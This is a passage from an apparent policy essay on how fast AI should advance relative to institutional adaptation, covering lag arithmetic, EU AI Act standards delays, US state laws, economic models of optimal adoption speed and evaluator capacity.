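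Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan partly answer this by calling society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. A hospital that patches its software quickly is safer whatever attackers can do. But patching and training take time, so the lag still matters for this group of harms. Slow adoption is a good reason not to impose a general speed limit for the sake of labour ministries, but a much weaker reason when the limit is meant to help security teams.

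### One year in several units

The next table puts recent yearly changes side by side. The periods differ, because no single year has good figures for every unit.

| Unit | Change in a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | four- to fivefold | 2010 to May 2024 |
| Effective compute | about 11-fold (rough estimate) | the decade to 2024 |
| Time horizon | between three- and fourfold | 2019 to 2025 |
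| Time horizon | about tenfold | late 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16.6 points | long-run trend |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | almost no change | 2023 to 2025 |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | down by about 0.1 or more | 2026 |
| Companies reporting an effect on profit | no change | 2026 |

In the eleven months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), AI advanced by 22 points on the ECI, well above the usual yearly rate, but made no progress as measured by log-perplexity.

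A regulator with a fixed delay of two years can look hopelessly behind or fully up to date, depending on the unit used to measure AI progress. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year, the regulator's rules suit AI that handles one-hour tasks when the best AI handles 100-hour tasks. On the ECI, the regulator is 33 points behind, which is 1.5 times the gap between GPT-4o and o3. At the end of 2025, a company that preferred log-perplexity could have told the same regulator that it was hardly behind at all. The choice of unit therefore leaves as much room for manipulation as Ogburn's choice of a starting date did.

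The people setting the pace could reduce this problem by choosing a unit for each institution according to its duties. A security team might use the time horizon on hacking tasks, and a labour ministry the share of employees who use AI daily. The rule for developers could use a different unit, just as governments limit carbon to limit temperature. Someone would then have to estimate how much a change in the developers' unit affects each institution's unit. Ivanov's comparison is an early attempt, since it links log-perplexity, which developers can control, to scores on tests of ability. Linking those scores to the number of filings a court receives or exams a school has to rewrite would take a second estimate, with data from the institutions.

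## Adding up lags when one institution waits for another

The bathtub model covered a single institution that responds to AI directly. When institutions have to wait for one another, the total lag also depends on the order in which they work. For example, a hospital cannot test its AI for safety until someone has written the test, and the writers may be waiting for a ministry to decide what the AI has to do.

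Steps form a serial chain if each one needs the output of the step before it. They are parallel if none needs anything from the others, so they can happen at the same time. Two one-year steps take two years in series and one year in parallel.

### Finding the longest path

Most real tasks include some steps that must wait for others and some that can run at the same time. Project planners have used the critical path method for such tasks since the 1950s, and it works for institutions too. The planner starts with the finished state, such as "inspectors have confirmed that hospitals use AI X-ray readers safely", and asks what has to exist before that can happen. The planner then asks the same about each answer, until the only steps left are ones that could start today. Each step gets a box with its duration inside, and an arrow connects two boxes wherever one step needs the other's output.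 The total time is the largest sum of durations along any path through the arrows.

The durations in this example are invented:

| Step | Has to wait for | Duration in months | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry decides the rule | nothing | 12 | month 12 |
| Standards body writes the test | the rule | 18 | month 30 |
| Ministry trains inspectors | the rule | 9 | month 21 |
| Hospitals install record-keeping software | nothing | 14 | month 14 |
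| Hospitals retrain radiologists | the test and the software | 6 | month 36 |
| Inspectors visit | trained inspectors and retrained radiologists | 3 | month 39 |

The durations add up to 62 months, but the task takes only 39, which is the length of the path through the rule, the test, the retraining and the visit. The hospitals could finish their software 16 months late without delaying anything.

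In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as that part's share of the running time allows. If a step takes up a share p of a serial chain and becomes s times faster, the whole chain becomes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Abolishing a step that takes 20% of the total time shortens the lag by only 20%. For an institution with a fixed delay, the maximum permitted rate of AI progress is the tolerated deficit divided by the lag, so shortening the lag by 20% raises that rate by 25%.

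Parallel steps can make the saving even smaller. If an AI system wrote the hospital test instantly, Amdahl's law would give a saving of 18 months. But the inspectors would still be in training until month 21 and would finish their visits in month 24, so the real saving would be 15 months. How much AI can help institutions keep up with AI therefore depends on which steps it speeds up.

### Delay and pace are different limits

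Once the ministry has decided the rule for X-rays, it can start on AI that prescribes drugs while the standards body is still writing the X-ray test. If every problem needs the same steps, and each step has its own staff who handle one problem at a time, the slowest step limits how often the system can take on a new problem. Here that step is writing the test, which takes the standards body 18 months. The system can therefore handle a new problem every 18 months, although each problem takes at least 39 months to complete all the steps.

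The tolerated deficit sets another limit, because problems arriving every 18 months leave about two unfinished at any time. The lower of the two limits applies:

- if people accept one unfinished problem on average, a new one can arrive every 39 months
- if they accept two, one can arrive every 19.5 months
- if they accept three or more, one can arrive every 18 months, because the standards body can't work any faster

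Reforms can affect pace and delay separately. A second team of test writers would raise the pace to one problem every 14 months, with the hospitals' software becoming the slowest step. Each problem would still take 39 months. Faster inspections would shorten that time without changing the pace.

Lags also add up when each institution responds in proportion to how far behind it is. Suppose a legislature responds to AI, a regulator responds to the legislature's laws, and firms respond to the regulator's rules, with time constants T₁, T₂ and T₃. At a steady rate of progress g, the legislature trails AI by gT₁. Its laws then also advance at rate g, so the regulator trails the laws by gT₂ and the firms trail the regulator by gT₃. The firms therefore trail AI by:

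D = g(T₁ + T₂ + T₃)

If the time constants are 3, 2 and 1 years and AI advances by 3 units a year, the firms are 18 units behind AI but only 3 units behind the current rules, so they would do well in a survey of compliance. If the tolerated deficit is 4 units, an analyst who looked only at the firms would permit 4 units of progress a year, six times what the whole chain can sustain.

### How late standards delayed the EU AI Act

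The European Union's AI Act involves a chain of this kind, whose dates are public. The Act places general duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards that supply the technical detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers.

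| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act, with most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and extends the deadline |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties |
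| 2 December 2027 | New start for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Sources give different dates for the extended deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation about the standards committee's work, gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the committee expected to deliver its first standards in the second half of 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for most of the standards.

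The postponement pushed back the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have started, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators explained in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that standards, alternative guidance and the national authorities that member states had to set up were all late. The legislators judged that keeping the original date risked raising companies' costs by more than it was worth.

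Standards and authorities are prepared in parallel, and both need to be ready by the day the duties start, so finishing the standards on time might not have been enough. A step that waits for many parallel processes is likely to be late even when each process is reliable. If each of the 27 member states independently had a 95% chance of setting up its authority on time, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 25%.

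The standards were slow partly because the committee needed agreement among participants from more than 20 countries on documents that were the first of their kind, and many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Adam Leon Smith described heated disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

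CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard on 30 July 2026, more than three years after the request. It covers how companies manage quality. The European Parliament's timeline dates the standard to October. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists its adoption on 12 July and entry into force on 14 October, which may explain the difference. The cybersecurity standard went out for public comment in May 2026, more than eight months after the due date listed in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*.

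CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards may not arrive until April 2027. The original plan gave companies 16 months between the arrival of the standards and the start of the duties. If the delayed standards arrive in April, companies will have about eight months, even though the duties have been postponed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission also has to review each standard before it can have legal effect.

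Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the reform as largely cosmetic and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. Even without the delay, the chain would have taken more than five years. The new start date for uses such as hiring is 80 months after the proposal, and meeting the original date would have cut that by 16 months, or 20%.

The duties could legally have started without the standards, because following a standard is only one way to comply. Legislators chose to wait because complying without one is harder and more expensive. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025 without standards. Companies could use a code of practice instead, and by October 2026 the Commission still had not requested standards for these models. An arrow in a dependency diagram can therefore represent a political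 decision about cost, which a government can reverse much faster than it can train experts.

### Shorter chains in American laws

American states have moved from signature to enforceable duties much faster.

| Law | Signed or published | Duties start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | about a year |
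| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | about half a year |
| Audits under Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 2028 | about a year and a half |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | July 2024 | December 2027 | 41 months |

The state laws are faster mainly because a company can comply without waiting for anyone else. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the main duties in New York and California, where large developers must publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an early federal draft closely followed the state laws. It would have required developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any important change within 30 days. A company can meet such a requirement in months, but it also decides much of what the requirement means. The shorter gap is weak evidence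 that California adapts faster than Europe, because the EU expects more before it considers the task finished.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first among the states. Companies need outside auditors to meet this requirement, and the audits start a year after the other duties.

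*Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the FRONTIER Act, a congressional bill on advanced AI, took only seven weeks to go from a discussion draft to a formal bill in July 2026. But drafting is a small part of the chain, and by early December the bill had not become law.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the draft SAFE AI Act stronger. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. But they say its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizon kept growing tenfold a year, AI could complete tasks about 30 times longer by then. The draft would also let a government testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow. If that power is among the delayed measures, a pacing policy would itself have an adaptation lag of at least 18 months.

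### Starting a step before the last one ends

Governments can shorten a chain by starting a step before the previous one is finished, at the risk of having to redo some of the work. If an early start saves s months but has a probability q of requiring r months of rework because the previous step changes, it saves time on average when s is greater than q × r.

The EU already did this by requesting standards 14 months before it published the Act. The European Commission later had to revise its request to match the final law. The early start probably still saved time, unless the changes added more than 14 months to the drafters' work.

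CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes further measures the standards bodies adopted that October. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a standard went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. Companies would get a standard sooner but may have to change their systems again when the next version arrives. The Commission also agreed to check drafts before the consultation, to find legal problems while they were still easy to fix.

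Provisional guidance also lets companies start early. The Commission is preparing guidelines in case the standards miss the 2027 date as well, but a company that builds its system around these guidelines may find that the final standard requires something different. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, let both sides learn before the duties apply. EU countries have until August 2027 to open at least one each, but a country that waits until then will learn too late to influence standards due in April.

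Emergency powers remove the wait for the most urgent cases. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost immediately, long before the permanent system was ready. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a targeted power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. But until the standards exist, officials would have to judge that danger without an agreed test, and could block a safe model or miss a dangerous one.

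*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a similar drawback in the Trump administration's de facto licensing of AI models. The administration acted without waiting for Congress, but by October 2026 it had not published the framework that the licensing relies on. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, and developers outside the arrangement could not prepare for its rules.

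### How a wrong diagram misleads

Counting the same months twice makes a lag look too long. The EU took 39 months to turn its proposal into a published law. The standards will have taken 47 months if the last ones arrive in April 2027, and companies will then have eight months to comply. These periods add up to 94 months, but the whole process takes 80 because legislators and standards bodies worked at the same time for 14 months. Using survey answers can lead to the same error. If companies say they need three years to comply and two of those are spent waiting for a standard, adding the standards body's two years counts the wait twice.

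Hidden dependencies make a lag look shorter than it is. Two standards may look parallel because neither refers to the other, yet need the same few experts. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), in September 2025 the technical board postponed work on all new AI standards proposals unconnected to the Commission's request until the committee had dealt with the public comments on the requested standards. A company waiting for a standard on an unrelated use of AI was therefore also waiting for work on the AI Act's standards, a dependency that a diagram of its own task would not have shown.

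Loops cause the most trouble because they can repeat any number of times, so the total lag has no upper limit. For example, the EU changed its request for standards because the law had changed, and later changed the law because the standards were late. An analyst therefore has to estimate the number of rounds. If each round takes r years and another follows with probability p, the expected total is r/(1 − p) years.

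Faster AI progress makes another round more likely, since the technology may have moved on before a draft is finished. Suppose each round takes a year and p, the chance of another round, is a quarter of the number of units AI advances in a year. At 1 unit a year, the lag is 16 months. Dividing a tolerated deficit of 4 units by that lag gives a maximum rate of 3 units a year. But at that rate the lag grows to four years and the deficit to 12 units, three times the tolerated level. The highest rate that stays within the limit is 2 units a year, and finding it requires solving for the lag and the rate together.

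## Deciding how large an adaptation deficit to accept

Even when a lag is calculated from published dates, like the EU's 80 months for high-risk AI rules, how large a deficit to accept is a value judgement. Researchers can estimate how many patients a hospital will harm if its safety checks are two years out of date, but whether that is too many depends on how we weigh those patients against others whose treatments would be delayed by slower AI.

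A government can set a limit on the deficit, as climate scientists did for the rate of warming. Alternatively, it can weigh the harm of moving too fast against the benefits lost to delay, and choose the deficit at which slightly faster progress would do as much harm as good.

The two methods can give different speed limits. Suppose each unit of AI progress is worth $16 billion, and a deficit of D units does D² billion dollars of harm a year. If an agency has a fixed delay of two years and AI advances by g units a year, the deficit is 2g and the annual net benefit is 16g − (2g)² billion dollars. This is highest at 2 units a year, when the deficit is 4. If the delay doubles to four years, a guardrail that caps the deficit at 4 units would halve the permitted rate to 1 unit a year. Maximizing net benefit would cut the rate to half a unit, with a deficit of only 2, because each unit of speed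 now adds twice as much to the deficit. On this reasoning, people should accept smaller deficits in slower institutions.

The example assumes that harm grows faster than the deficit. If every extra unit of deficit added the same amount of harm, the calculated optimum would be either no progress at all or progress without limit.

### Workers who take decades to move

Economists have worked out a best speed for automation from how slowly workers adjust. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, assume that people who lose their jobs to machines take a long time to find new work and can't borrow much in the meantime. Firms ignore that automation lowers these workers' incomes early on, when they are short of money. For example, a machine might cost workers $100 this year and add $110 to their incomes next year. This looks worthwhile at an interest rate of 5%, but to someone who could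 borrow only at 25%, next year's $110 is worth $88 today, less than the $100 lost.

Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about equality. In their calibrated model, the best speed is considerably lower than the market's, and slowing down raises welfare by 4%. Much of the argument still holds when social insurance is generous.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another cost that firms ignore, the demand lost when laid-off workers buy less from everyone. According to the paper, each of N competing firms bears only 1/N of the lost demand its own automation causes. The correcting tax equals the rest, or 90% of the loss in a market with ten firms.

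*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies how gradual such changes should be. In its model, a new technology replaces workers in some jobs at a falling cost, those workers leave for other jobs at a constant yearly rate, and everyone is better off in the end. For routine jobs in the United States, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7% of the affected workers leave each year, so about three-quarters are still in them after ten years. This is a proportional response with a time constant of 37 years.

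They recommend a temporary tax on the technology. Leaving out a similar term for workers in other jobs, the formula is:

tax = (affected workers' wages ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to those workers) × (% fall in their wages when use of the technology rises by 1%)

If their wages are twice the spending, a dollar is worth 20% more to them than to the average person, and the wage effect is 0.25%, the tax is 2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 10%. It falls to zero as workers move to other jobs. For routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax was 7.5 to 10% between 1985 and 1995, followed by a gradual phase-out.

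They also examined Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. Under their model, a quarter of the original tariffs would still have been in place ten years later. Colombia's speed would have been right only if about 20% of affected workers had changed jobs each year, but the actual figure was about 3%.

Supporters of pacing can't rely directly on these results, because Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slower technical progress, even without a tax. A small tax wastes little and raises money that the government can give back, while slower progress protects the same wages but loses output and raises no money. The model therefore supports slowing the use of AI in particular jobs, but not a general limit on what AI can do.

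### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for going slowly is stronger when society can't reverse a mistake. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of schools that adopt language models, find that pupils learn less, and can no longer get rid of the models.

In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors that use the new technology can't switch back, and the harm is greater the more powerful the technology has become. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. A sector should switch only when:

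this year's gain > (chance of disaster this year) × (chance of being stuck) × (everything the sector would then lose)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. To justify adoption, the yearly gain must exceed 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of the lifetime loss. After 20 years without a disaster, this threshold falls to about 0.2%. Sectors where a disaster would do little harm should adopt the technology first, and the most dangerous ones decades later.

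If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because more powerful technology does more harm in a disaster and a delay now sacrifices relatively little when the distant future is very valuable. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, faster improvement should instead shorten adoption.

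These timetables assume that society learns as much by waiting as by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn to use it safely by starting early, which would favour trials in a few sectors. Their model concerns adoption, so, like *Optimal Gradualism*, it doesn't directly justify a limit on developers.

### What delay costs

If AI adds 1.8 percentage points to economic growth, a one-year delay leaves income about 1.8% lower in every later year for as long as the faster growth lasts. The loss could be far greater for people who are ill or old.

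In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under those assumptions, launching it immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

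Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model, people should wait as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than people lose to ordinary deaths in that year. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the extra year must reduce that risk by about 2 percentage points. If researchers can cut the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. If they can halve it each year, the best delay is 2.6 years.

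How much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile depends heavily on the promised benefit. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, an extra year of waiting needs to reduce the risk by just 0.3 percentage points. A slowdown that gives institutions time to adapt could meet that threshold much more easily than the one for a larger benefit.

Bostrom often favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers learn most from the finished system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also notes that a pause could backfire by coming too early and discrediting later pauses, pushing development into the military, or becoming permanent.

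In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Under Bostrom's model, older people should be in more of a hurry, and Haggstrom, at 58, is older than most people alive. The model also counts only people who exist now, a view that Bostrom, in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, wrote he would not endorse all things considered. Counting future generations would make extinction a much greater loss.

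The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs the same risk against income. People should keep using advanced AI as long as:

(yearly chance of extinction) × (value of a year of life, in years of consumption) ≤ (yearly growth from AI)

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about six times yearly consumption. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk at today's incomes is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. People should therefore stop immediately if the risk is 2%, but if it is 1% they should continue until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

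How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more common assumption, that extra money loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% risk of extinction. Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration.

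Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction more than higher incomes do. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt AI. Under the more cautious assumption about money, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for fast growth alone, and up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate.

Neither of Jones's models lets people make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024) added that possibility in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in 2025, found that a pause is best in some cases.

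### Changing the discount rate and the risk

A discount rate measures how much less a benefit counts for each year people have to wait for it. The next table shows the results when either this rate or the assumed risk changes. The figures for Acemoglu and Lensman come from putting new values into their adoption rule. Those for Jones use the extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption unlimited, with the cautious assumption about money.

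| Model | Original result | Change | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman, slower-improving AI | full adoption after 43 years | discount rate of 6%, not 4% | 31 years |
| Acemoglu and Lensman, faster-improving AI | 59 years | discount rate of 6%, not 4% | 24 years |
| Acemoglu and Lensman, slower-improving AI | 43 years | 5% chance of danger, not 20% | 24 years |
| Acemoglu and Lensman, faster-improving AI | 59 years | 5% chance of danger, not 20% | 35 years |
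| Bostrom, 50% risk, falling by 1% a year | launch at once | discount rate of 3%, not zero | wait 29 years |
| Bostrom, 50% risk, halving every year | wait 3.9 years | discount rate of 3%, not zero | wait 3.9 years |
| Jones, no effect on lifespan | accept up to 7% risk | much lower discount rate | 3% |
| Jones, AI halves the death rate | accept up to 30% risk | much lower discount rate | 91% |

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that AI should be adopted more slowly if it improves faster. This holds at a discount rate of 4% but not at 6%. At 4%, the faster technology improves almost as quickly as people discount the future, which makes a permanent loss enormous. The result still holds if the risk is lower, although adoption then takes much less time.

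In Jones's model, caring more about the future makes people more careful if AI only makes them richer, but far less careful if AI also lets everyone live longer. The discount rate hardly affects Bostrom's answer when safety work is fast, because the best delay is only a few years anyway. For a pacing policy, the speed of safety work is therefore often more important to estimate than the discount rate, and it is easier to study.

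### When a hard limit makes sense

Acemoglu and Lensman's model favours caution but doesn't require a guardrail, since a tax set at the right level for each sector would work equally well. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a reason to prefer a hard limit. In their model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it, and the firm may know more about the dangers than the regulator does. The regulator also doesn't know what share of the harm to others the firm ignores.

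Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should work out how far it would expand the technology if it made the decision itself, cap the firm at that level, and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. No other policy gives society a better worst-case result. A firm may stay below the cap to avoid a mistake it couldn't undo, and society also benefits from that caution. They add that a slower pace can also give society time to build institutions, and that their result still holds in that case.

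A hard limit also makes sense when harm rises steeply beyond some point. For example, a security team may cope with a growing deficit until attackers find flaws faster than the team can fix them. If nobody knows exactly where that point is, the limit should leave a margin below it.

The case for keeping the deficit small is weaker when a government can compensate people later. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, payments aimed at the affected workers would make even a tax unnecessary. But governments often fail to make such payments. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that the US programme for workers hurt by trade paid out less than one extra cent for every dollar of income they lost. A government that relies on compensation to justify a larger deficit should have the programme running first.

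One policy can combine both methods. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports a fixed tax on research and development up to a hard quota. A pacing policy could similarly charge developers when the likely harm is repairable and forbid further progress when it isn't.

A guardrail may also allow much more risk than it seems to. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project suggested limiting each leading company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe to, for example, 1% a month. If three companies stayed at that limit for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%.

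Some guardrails can't be met together. Gan considers a government that promises to limit the monthly risk to about 1.6% per company and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival can't overtake. In this scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Putting all computing power into safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months, so meeting the limit would take at least 17 months. The government has 30 months, including the permitted delay, but must also develop the AI in that time. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the government can't keep both promises under any policy.

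If research is at least 69% as productive, one policy that works is to spend a year on safety alone and then follow the original AI development schedule a year late. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% in the standard full-speed case to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

The 75% is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, while surveys of AI researchers have given medians of 5 to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10%, and the monthly limit and the productivity of research stayed the same, the minimum time for safety work would fall from 17 months to about six. The government could then keep its promises much more easily, though the lower risk would give it less reason to make them.

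### Who sets the limit

Faster AI often harms different people from the ones it benefits. In Lehr and Restrepo's study of Chinese imports, workers in the affected industries lost the equivalent of 9.5 to 12% of their lifetime consumption. They made up only 1.6% of the American workforce, and most other people gained. A majority voting in its own interest would have accepted almost any deficit in help for those workers.

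Developers have a different conflict of interest. A firm that bears only part of the harm will adopt a technology too early, and Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms may also adopt it in the most dangerous sectors first. Disinformation, for example, can damage democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors should accept larger gambles with survival than would be good for humanity.

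Preferences also differ among the public. On Bostrom's assumptions, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should accept more risk, because extra income is worth more to them. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would therefore favour moving faster. That holds only if new medicines and income reach them, and a government could make faster progress conditional on a plan for delivering both.

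The institutions that have to adapt shouldn't choose the tolerated deficit alone either. An agency could ask for a small deficit to justify a larger budget, or a large one to hide its failures. An elected legislature has a better claim to decide, provided it publishes how much harm it expects at the chosen deficit and who it expects to be harmed. A separate body could measure the deficit, so the legislature can't quietly change the definition when the limit becomes inconvenient.

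A legislature answers only to its own voters, though. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant observed that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries and usually give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. If the US Congress slowed AI to protect American courts and workers, patients in Kenya might wait longer for a cure. They would have no vote on that delay, or on the risk if Congress chose not to slow AI.

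## Finding the institution that limits the pace

Once a legislature has chosen a tolerated deficit for each institution, every institution has its own speed limit. AI can follow only one, so somebody has to find the limiting institution, the one whose adaptation permits the lowest rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. List everything that has to adapt, counting institutions that wait for one another as a single entry.
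2. Calculate the rate of AI progress that each entry permits, from its tolerated deficit and its lag or capacity.
3. Convert the rates into one unit and take the lowest.
4. Ask whether that institution really has to keep up before AI advances. If it doesn't, remove it and take the next lowest rate.

Suppose a labour ministry can handle a rise of 6 percentage points a year in the share of employees who use AI daily. If each tenfold increase in the time horizon adds 3 points to that share, the ministry can handle two tenfold increases a year.

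### The law of the minimum

Liebig's law of the minimum, a rule from farming, explains why the lowest rate matters. In the 19th century, Carl Sprengel and Justus von Liebig argued that a crop grows only as much as its scarcest nutrient allows, so adding nitrogen to soil that lacks phosphorus doesn't help. "Scarcest" means scarcest relative to need. Crops need far more nitrogen than iron, so they can run short of nitrogen even when the soil contains less iron than nitrogen.

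A faster institution can limit the pace of AI progress more than a slower one. Suppose a legislature takes five years to respond to AI and a security team takes three months. People will let the law fall 15 units of AI progress behind, because judges can stretch old laws to cover new cases. They will let the security team fall only half a unit behind, because attackers can use a new flaw within days. If these delays stay fixed, the legislature allows 15 ÷ 5 = 3 units of progress a year and the security team allows 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. The security team therefore sets the limit, even though it responds 20 times as fast.

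Now add a group of outside evaluators who can handle 3.2 units a year, and suppose the government speeds up whichever institution is limiting.

| | Security team permits | Legislature permits | Evaluators permit | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reform | 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Security team halves its lag | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Legislature cuts its delay to four years | 4 | 3.75 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

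Doubling the team's speed raises the overall limit by only half, because the legislature then becomes the slowest institution. Reforming the legislature then raises the limit by even less, because the evaluators' rate is only slightly higher. A government that pays for a reform therefore needs to know the second-lowest rate as well as the lowest.

Eliyahu Goldratt's *The Goal* (1984), which introduced the theory of constraints, turned this idea into a routine for factory managers. A manager should find the slowest machine, get as much as possible out of it, run the rest of the factory at its speed, and only then pay for more capacity. When another machine becomes the slowest, the manager starts again. Slowing AI corresponds to the third step. By this reasoning, before slowing AI, a government should cut waste at the limiting institution, such as the duplicate scoring an audit found at NIST.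 It should then raise the limit on AI's pace whenever new capacity allows.

Liebig's law assumes that nothing can replace a missing nutrient, but institutions can sometimes do part of each other's work. For example, evaluators who discover a model's hacking skills before its release give security teams time to prepare. In such cases, the lowest individual rate is too strict a limit on AI progress. It can also be too loose, because evaluators and security teams hire from the same small pool of experts, so expanding one may slow the other.

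### Four candidates

The table compares four institutions that people often mention in arguments about pacing.

| Institution | What adaptation consists of | Best available timescale | What fails if it trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Tests hard enough for the newest models, and access to run them before release | 14 to 90 days per model, judging by proposed waiting periods | Nobody independent knows what a model can do until it is in use |
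| Cyber defence | Fixing the flaws AI can find, and installing the fixes | Two weeks for a serious flaw, but years for the current backlog | Attackers break into banks, hospitals and power grids |
| Frontier regulation | Laws in force, and officials able to check compliance | 3 months from signature to duties in California; 80 months from proposal to duties in the EU | Nobody can stop a careless developer |
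| Workplaces and retraining | Reorganised jobs, and new work for people who lose theirs | About a year at one software company; a time constant of 37 years for Americans in routine jobs | Workers lose income, often for years |

The evaluators' timescale is the least certain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic less than three months after the company committed to the idea, so access can come quickly when a developer wants it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. These chosen waiting periods may differ greatly from the time a thorough test takes.

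Even at 90 days per model, if three developers each finished a major model every four months, the evaluators would have 810 days of work a year, more than two teams could do. They also need new tests when models can pass the old ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which simulate attacks with many steps. The institute therefore needs a harder range to measure the next model, and designing it may well take longer than running it.

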